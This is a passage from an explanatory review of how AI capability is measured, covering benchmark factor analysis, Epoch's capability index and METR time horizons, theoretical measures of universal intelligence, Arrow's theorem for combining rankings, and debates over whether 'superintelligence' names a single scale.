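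(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

Effective dimensionality equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variation, and k if k components share it equally. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public ranking, reported six scores per model but had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. A benchmark of how well models call software functions lists 20 categories but had an effective dimensionality of 1.5. BigCodeBench, which has only one label, practical coding, had an effective dimensionality of 29, although only eight or nine of its dimensions were distinguishable from chance. The number of subjects a benchmark lists is therefore a poor guide to how many abilities it separates.

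A ranking can be unstable even when the scores behind it are low-dimensional. When Sha and Zhao gave the leaderboard's six scores random weights, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model with the highest plain average ranked 441st out of 4,576 in maths.

The count also depends on which models are tested. Sha and Zhao found that scores for competition maths and multi-step reasoning correlated at +0.50 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the change of sign to differences in model size.

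### Size and release date as shared causes

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and this alone can produce a general factor. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.49, but among models of the same size the correlation will be zero.

To check how much of the correlation among real scores comes from model size, Kearns predicted each model's score on each kind of task from its parameter count, then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as that among people's test scores. Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, since it ignores how much text a model trained on.

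Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, which seems too strong. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation, but size accounted for less than half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then converted the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped rise of scores with size. After this conversion the largest factor's share was only 41%, and it stayed at 41% when Kearns added size to the analysis. The conversion, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have reduced the dominant factor's share. When Zhu tried a similar conversion on newer models, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%, so rescaling the scores can evidently change how dominant a factor looks.

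Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, so researchers adjust for release date instead. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of five tests. Removing this trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Zhu's adjustment lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

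A school could run into the same problem if it gave the same reading and maths tests to all its pupils from five to fifteen. It would find a very strong general factor that mostly reflected age. The factor would be real, because older children do read and calculate better, but it would be little help in comparing two ten-year-olds. In the same way, an AI model's general score may mainly reflect its size and how recent it is. That is useful for following progress over several years, but a company choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know how those two differ.

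A shared cause also limits what the general factor can predict. If scores rise together because developers build bigger models, they should keep rising together as long as developers keep building bigger ones. But a developer who raises one score in some other way may not raise the others. For example, the small model trained on Chatbot Arena conversations more than doubled its win rate on Arena prompts without gaining any general knowledge.

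Burnell and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on all three of their factors. But *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). They suggest that a change that improves one ability may impair another. The comparison covers only 29 models that also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than the training experiments, where researchers changed one thing at a time.

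### Whether the general factor is weakening

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also divides the models by release date and analyses each period separately. The four tests cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
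| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The paper's explanation is that companies at first all used larger models and more data, so every ability rose together, and then began to specialise, with some building models that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but four models are too few to test whether the last figure differs from chance, and no second component passed the test in any period that had enough models. Ceilings on the scores could also explain some of the decline. By 2025 the best models had nearly full marks on several of the older tests. When all the models score about 95%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which does not correlate across tests. This is range restriction, which also affects studies of job applicants.

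The paper removes the general component from five tests and finds that the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, with seven of them negative. It takes this as evidence that models gain on one ability by losing on another, but the arithmetic would produce this average without any trade-off. The general component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so they cannot all rise together. If they vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

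The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative than the average. Competition maths and advanced science still correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school maths and coding at 0.53. This suggests that models have relative strengths in one pair or the other, much as a pupil may do well in both languages and sciences but better in languages.

### Predicting a missing score

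Zhu also tested the single factor on four of the 12 benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with software tools. Zhu hid one of these four at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. The simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%.

The gain is small, but under Zhu's main method it was clearly larger than chance. Parallel analysis had found no second factor because the second component had an eigenvalue of 0.91 and needed about 1.57 to count as one. A component below that threshold can still slightly improve a prediction. Methods that assume straight-line relationships did better with three factors, while methods based on decision trees did better with the average, although they predicted less well overall. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of what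 distinguishes models, but that there is still a case for publishing the benchmarks separately.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of test scores works only if every model has taken the same tests, which AI models rarely have. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks when scores approach 100%, and early models score close to zero on new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this problem with a *capability index*, a single number for each model computed from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

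They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. They assume that a model's score depends only on the gap between C and D, and that it follows an S-shaped curve, flat when the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy and steep in between. The usual way to get such a curve is to start from the odds of success, s/(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction. A score of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. The assumption is that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the gap:

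ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

Here α is the benchmark's slope, which is larger when a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score. Solving for s gives the equation behind the index:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They estimate GPT-4's C at 1.60, so the formula gives it a score of 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%, on WinoGrande. GPT-5, with a C of 2.65, gets 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, the two models would score 20% and 41%. The gap between their scores would be about twice as large as on WinoGrande, even though the gap in capability is the same.

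The equation can connect models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose that model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A's odds are 4 to 1 on the easy benchmark and 1 to 4 on the hard one, so any model's odds should be 16 times better on the easy one. If model B has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, its odds on the easy one should be 16 to 1, a score of 94%. Ho and colleagues applied the equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using a computer to search for the values of C, D and α that came closest to reproducing 1,324 actual scores.

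The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves each gap unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α also gives the same predictions. Epoch's published version uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 75 would not mean that a model is half as capable as GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues write that the method assumes a single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". They chose this assumption because it was the simplest to try, and it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81% of the variation on average. Its errors also follow a pattern, showing differences between companies' models that a single index hides. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one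 that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reported a related result, a second component in benchmark scores with the Claude models at one end.

### Time horizons

Another popular measure of progress uses a familiar unit, time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and at more of the shorter ones, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

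Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's figures and found a close match to the logarithm of the horizon. The index explained 85% of its variation, whereas a typical single benchmark explained 62%. With the horizon in minutes, the relationship was

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon therefore doubles whenever C rises by (ln 2)/3.69, or about 0.19. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the best models' C was rising by about 0.55 a year, so the horizon was doubling roughly every four months.

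This agreement is evidence that the index measures more than skill at one set of tests. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because newer models tend to score higher on both measures, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate.

### Straight lines and exponential curves

The best models have improved along a nearly straight line on a graph of the index, but along an ever steeper curve on a graph of time horizons in minutes. The first looks like steady progress and the second like explosive growth, even though the formula converts either measure into the other. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the index.

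| Model | Index C | e^C | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 5.0 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 8.1 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 14.2 | 181 minutes |

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in the index, twice as large in the e^C column, and eight times as large in minutes. All three columns rank the models in the same order.

It might seem that the benchmark scores could at least choose between C and e^C, but they cannot. If we write C* for e^C and D* for e^D, the equation for the score becomes

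score = 1 / (1 + (D*/C*)^α)

This version makes the same prediction for every model on every benchmark, so the data fit both versions equally well, but progress in C* is exponential. Ho and colleagues get a straight line because they chose to write capability as a difference from difficulty instead of a ratio. The equal steps in the index are therefore a convention, like the equal steps in IQ that come from fitting scores to a normal curve. On this argument, the index is an ordinal scale that looks like an interval scale.

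*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a survey of academic studies of AI, found that the typical paper tested a model 10.45 index points below the best one available at the time. It describes this gap as about 1.3 times the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The finding that researchers usually test outdated models depends only on the order of the scores, but the 1.3 ratio also requires a point to represent the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. The ratio would change if Epoch published e^C instead of C.

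Defenders of the index can reply that its steps have a meaning. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each extra unit of C multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, whether the model is weak or strong. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same unit multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The index would be a true interval scale for success on benchmark questions if every benchmark had the same slope, but the slopes differ. Better odds of answering maths questions are also not the same thing as more mathematical ability, just as higher Iowa test scores did not always mean that Chicago's pupils knew more.

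Time horizons do have a real unit, since four hours is twice as long as two. Minutes may be the right scale for someone who wants to know how much work to hand over to an AI model, and growth in minutes has been exponential. But minutes give odd results as a measure of capability. By the formula, GPT-4.5's horizon is 23 minutes, and GPT-5's is 158 minutes longer. The step between these two successive models would then be about seven times as large as all the progress before it.

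The length of a task also depends on who does it. If METR had timed people who work half as fast, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same because the ratios between horizons would not change. Claims about how fast horizons double are therefore more secure than claims about how much capability a model has gained.

Sudden changes of pace can also remain after a change of scale. Suppose that the index rises by 0.4 a year and then, from some date, by 0.8 a year. On the e^C scale, the rate of improvement also doubles on that date, as it does under any smooth conversion that keeps the order. A sharp break in the curve therefore cannot come from the choice of scale, although a gradual bend may. Ho and colleagues propose using their index to detect such breaks, in case AI begins to speed up its own development. They would still have to rule out a change in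 the tests as the cause. If many new maths and coding benchmarks appear just as developers start training models for maths and coding, the index may rise faster partly because it now gives those abilities more weight.

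## Arguments about whether any single scale could rank all minds

Epoch's index compares AI models by their answers to particular sets of questions. A much more ambitious idea is that every possible mind, whether a mouse, a person or a machine nobody has built yet, has some amount of intelligence and therefore a place on one scale. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such an amount exists.

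### The line from animals to superintelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this idea the linear model and traces it through the AI literature. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

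In a 2008 book chapter, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people treat the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the intelligence scale, when they would be almost indistinguishable on a scale that included all minds.

Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't claim that minds differ only in how much intelligence they have. Good's and Bostrom's definitions compare the machine with people one activity at a time and don't mention a scale. Bostrom also noted that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators are better at arithmetic. Yudkowsky stressed that possible minds vary far more than human minds. A single scale becomes important when these writers describe progress. Bostrom, for example, described a machine reaching rough parity with a human and later with all of humanity combined, and those milestones require an overall comparison.

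Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it can be ordered from less to more. But an order is not enough, because two scales can rank every mind identically while one shows steady growth and the other exponential growth, as with Epoch's C and e^C.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Most people who draw the line don't explain how to find a mind's place on it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave a formula. They reviewed dozens of definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they wrote as

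Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

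There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves the weight for each extra bit in an environment's description, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with 30 bits. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that reason the same way.

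The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others. It ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Legg and Hutter are unsure about people, but suggest that they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses.

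No program can compute K for every environment, so a practical test has to approximate the measure, as Legg and Veness (2011) tried to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The choice of weights is a more serious problem, since the need to approximate would not alone make the definition wrong. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if simple explanations are the best guesses about an unknown world, someone could reasonably think that succeeding in a complicated world shows more intelligence than succeeding in a simple one.

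### How the choice of programming language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in theoretical terms, the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose one language describes a maze in 10 bits and a card game in 20, and another language does the reverse. Agent P has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent Q has the opposite. If these were the only environments, P would score about nine times as high as Q in the first language, and switching to the second would swap their scores.

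Legg and Hutter knew about this but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, which limits the effect, but a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none. The rules allow a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, every agent that happens to make the right first choice scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. With similar constructions, they prove that the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on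 one machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. They also prove that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine. They describe the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, as "entirely subjective".

A defender could object that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory rule for excluding them. A rule could require that programs translate into a standard language with few extra bits, but someone would still have to choose that language. The theorems describe the worst case, so rankings based on ordinary languages may still agree on most of the comparisons that interest people. That agreement would make the measure useful without making any one version of it correct.

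### Chollet's measure of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a program's performance on a task does not measure its intelligence, because developers can raise performance by supplying more training examples. A program with enough stored examples can master any video game by looking up the nearest situation it has seen, without being able to do anything else. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the public got access to it, ordinary players within days found ways to beat it reliably.

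Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system knew about the task at the start, and *experience* is what it learned from practice. If two programs reach the same skill at a game, and one needed 10 units of priors and experience while the other needed 100, the first is ten times as efficient. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of a good solution that practice doesn't supply. If the shortest program that plays well is 1,000 bits long, and producing it from the shortest program that did perfectly in practice takes 200 bits, the difficulty is 0.2.

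This measure still has the weighting problem. Someone has to choose which tasks to include and how much each is worth, and Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". If one student learns languages quickly and dancing slowly, and another does the opposite, their ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets. The definition also assumes a fixed reference machine.

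Chollet rejects any absolute scale of intelligence and would measure it on the tasks that matter to people. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Scores for running, swimming and sit-ups would probably all correlate, so there would be a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

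Measures of learning can also rank minds differently from measures of performance. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn some things faster but the adult can do far more. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, uses abstract puzzles that are easy for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

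### Different averages, different winners

Suppose two agents take two tests, each marked out of 100. A plain average, or arithmetic mean, adds an agent's two scores and divides by two. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, so a very low score on one test is harder to make up for on the other.

| Agent | First test | Second test | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
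| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 52.0 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 54.8 |

A ranks higher by the arithmetic mean and B by the geometric mean. The choice between the two means depends on whether a great strength should make up for a weakness, which can't be determined from the scores.

Each average also depends on an assumption about the scale. If the examiner marks the second test out of 200, its scores double to 60 and 120. The arithmetic means become 75 and 85, and B wins, although no answers have changed. B still has the higher geometric mean, but that ranking depends on where zero is. If the examiner instead adds 100 points to every score, the geometric means become 157.2 and 154.9, and A wins. Intelligence tests have neither the comparable units that arithmetic means need nor the meaningful zero that geometric means need.

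Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that AI researchers measure *generality*, a system's expected performance across a range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They add that an average is not enough, because a system that fails only on the easiest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. Measuring generality avoids assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence causes the scores. But someone still has to decide how often each task appears in the range, which amounts to choosing weights.

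### Arrow's theorem

Using only the rankings from each test would avoid the problem of units. The tests would then work like voters, each ranking the candidates from best to worst. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates and at least two voters, no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
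- If every voter ranks A above B, the result does too.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on any third candidate.
- No single voter always decides the result.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the difficulty, ranking three AI models by how accurately, quickly and briefly they answered questions about formal logic.

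| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produces a cycle and cannot rank the three models. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of models and measures and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

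Averaging each model's ranks across measures always produces an overall ranking, but adding a weak model can change the order of the others. In the subject of world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate of 16 models, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

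*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies Arrow's theorem to *ordinal* benchmarks, which combine rankings. The theorem doesn't apply in the same way to *cardinal* benchmarks, which combine the scores themselves, but their results depend on the units used for the scores. The project's page at Social Foundations reports that, across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, trivial changes altered the overall result more easily when rankings differed more from task to task. A scale for all minds would have to combine far more varied tasks than any of these benchmarks, so its rankings would probably be even less stable.

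Developers can also exploit the rule for combining rankings. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training a model on a benchmark's data as a way to manipulate the vote.

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but minds could still be ranked by a method that works for the sets found in practice, which often follow a pattern. When three models answered questions about ageing, a different one came first on each of accuracy, speed and brevity, yet one version of GPT-4 beat each of the other two on two of the three measures. Across nearly 200,000 comparisons, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, against 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A single ranking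 is therefore easiest to defend where the tests mostly agree, as they do for many AI benchmarks.

### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), the technology writer Kevin Kelly called human thinking "only one species of thinking". In a 2017 essay for the magazine Backchannel, he argued that superhuman AI is a myth.

Kelly starts, as Hodos and Campbell did, from the fact that evolution is not a ladder, but that doesn't rule out ranking species by ability. Kelly's stronger premise is that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and each species has its own mixture. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things.

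Kelly adds that nobody has a measure that ranks a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. This doesn't follow, because the lack of an agreed measure shows only that some pairs are hard to compare, and a phrase can have a clear meaning in some cases and not in others.

Another argument is that engineers cannot optimise every dimension of a design, so a general-purpose mind will do each job worse than a specialist. Kelly infers that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical activity, even 200 years after the industrial revolution.

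A trade-off limits what a machine can do with a fixed amount of resources, but a machine may have more resources than a person. Suppose a machine has 100 units of capacity and puts ten into each of ten abilities. A specialist that puts all 100 into one ability will beat it there, but a person with five units in each ability will lose to the machine at everything. Kelly has shown at most that specialised machines will beat general ones. Training can also improve several abilities together. For example, the model that Damani and colleagues trained became both better calibrated and more accurate on other subjects.

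Kelly's two conclusions also conflict. Kelly can predict that no machine will do everything better than people only if "better than people at everything" means something.

Kelly reported finding no evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort, so progress comes one level at a time. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, but anyone who says the same of intelligence still has to explain why it should be measured in minutes.

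### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against the linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, but add that a being must reach its goals by using information. They argue that the number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and that a being can do well with some and badly with others. For example, a chess program can't find its way to city hall, and people can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation.

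Their central premise is that nobody can list and weight all these goals without making arbitrary choices. One formula may give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, will give a very different result. Using human abilities as the standard would settle the weights, but only by favouring what humans happen to be good at. They also argue that when abilities correlate weakly, reducing them to one number loses a huge amount of information.

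The last point is weaker for comparisons among people or among AI models. They cite Gardner's theory of separate intelligences, which fits poorly with the positive correlations among people's test scores, and AI models' scores also correlate. Their argument is more convincing for comparisons between very different kinds of beings, because even a strong correlation among people gives no reason to expect the same pattern in octopuses or machines.

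Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a *strange intelligence*, one with unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses. They conclude that an error no person would make, such as an image-recognition program mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, is poor evidence that an AI lacks general intelligence, though critics often treat such errors as proof. Optical illusions fool people, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test is equally poor evidence that an AI model has broad ability, because the correlations that make the test informative were measured in people.

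They also predict that people will keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures. Their argument about scales doesn't establish this. Different architectures are likely to produce different patterns of strengths, but a machine could still be better than people at everything.

### Being ahead without a scale

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by Princeton CITP in 2017, the computer scientist Edward Felten replied to Kelly that a machine could be more intelligent than a person by being ahead on every dimension. He compared this to playing centre field in baseball, which requires several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and is therefore a better centre fielder however the skills are weighted.

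If a machine is better than a person at everything, it ranks above that person however the abilities are weighted or measured. This is called Pareto dominance. It gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning at least in this case, and it avoids the problems with averages, which depend on the choice of weights and units.

The reply needs a list of dimensions. A reader commenting on Felten's essay objected that we know the skills of a centre fielder much better than the components of intelligence. Leike and Hutter's work supports this objection by proving that if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other. Whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. So someone has to limit the list to dimensions that are relevant for some purpose. This is still easier than choosing weights, because people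 who disagree about whether medicine matters more than engineering can agree to include both.

Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities" requires a machine to beat people at every activity, so a single exception would disqualify it. Bostrom's "virtually all" is more practical but brings back a form of weighting, because the result depends on how the activities are divided. Suppose a machine beats people at 19 activities out of 20, or 95% of the list, and loses only at handling objects. If someone divides handling objects into 20 skills and the machine loses at all of them, it is ahead on only 19 out of 39, although its abilities are the same.

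### Indexes that are useful without being unique

Defenders of a single scale can also admit that its weights are partly arbitrary but deny that this matters much. No basket of goods is uniquely correct for measuring inflation, so if rents rise while phones get cheaper, the inflation rate depends on the basket. But if the price of nearly everything doubles, any sensible basket will cost roughly twice as much.

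The same test works for minds. Suppose we rank them by a weighted average of two abilities, with weight w on the first. A machine with scores of 90 and 30 ranks above a person with 50 and 60 only if w is above 43%, so reasonable people could disagree about which is ahead. If the machine improves its second score to 55, it ranks higher whenever w is above 11%. The machine still does not dominate, because the person is better at the second ability, but only someone who gave the first ability very little weight would rank the person higher.

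Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no formula is uniquely correct, but that doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. An index is reasonably safe to use when a wide range of plausible weights and ways of averaging produce the same order. That is often true of two AI models released a few years apart, but probably not of a crow and a monkey. For a system with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it, an overall score would mostly reflect the choice of weights.

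### What follows for the word "superintelligence"

The word "superintelligence" makes sense if it means being far better than people at a stated list of tasks, which is a comparison with people rather than an amount of something. Two machines could both be superintelligent without either being more intelligent than the other, if one were better at physics and the other at persuasion. Phrases such as "a thousand times smarter than a human" have no clear meaning unless the speaker specifies a scale with a true zero.

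The objections to a single scale do not show that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Good's intelligence explosion depends on one ability, designing better machines, so a machine could start it while remaining worse than people at many other things. Kelly also doubts that progress will be rapid, arguing that every kind of thinking probably has a limit and that science needs experiments that take months or years however clever the scientist is. Those arguments would be just as strong if intelligence were a single quantity.

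The arguments do undermine the idea that machines will reach human level at one moment and pass it the next. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, warn that anyone waiting for a machine with roughly human abilities may fail to recognise a very capable one with a different pattern of strengths. Forecasters who predict when AI will surpass people should therefore specify which tasks they mean.

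## Capability profiles and multiple objectives as alternatives

A *capability profile* lists a separate score for each ability and gives no total. Researchers have built several profiles for AI models since 2025, partly because any overall ranking of minds depends on how much each ability should count, which is disputed. Similarly, people who train AI systems can pursue several objectives at once, or pursue one only up to a limit, instead of maximising a single metric.

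### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI score".

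| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Maths | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The test for storing memories includes recalling a story after a delay and following a user's earlier corrections without a reminder. Both models scored zero on it. The definition specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train on the answers. Anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may reach different totals.

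Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities separately, then add the scores together for convenience, though they warn that the total could mislead. A system that stored no long-term memories could still score 90%, despite having a form of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. A sum fits this comparison badly, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. They therefore recommend publishing the profile as well as the total.

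The weights can greatly change a score below 100%, but they don't affect whether a system reaches 100%, which requires full marks for everything. If knowledge, literacy and maths counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three kinds of memory counted for 20% each instead, it would score 44%. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 whatever the weights, because it is at least as good at all ten abilities. However, its actual score of 57% does not mean that it had covered 57% of the distance to human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two models on the definition's website, and both models are now old.

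*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits this kind of definition with specifying which people a machine must match, but notes that it leaves open whether a machine qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it.

### Penalising weak abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

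average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is an ability's score as a percentage of full marks, and the lower p is, the less strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Two scores of 50 give 50 for every p.

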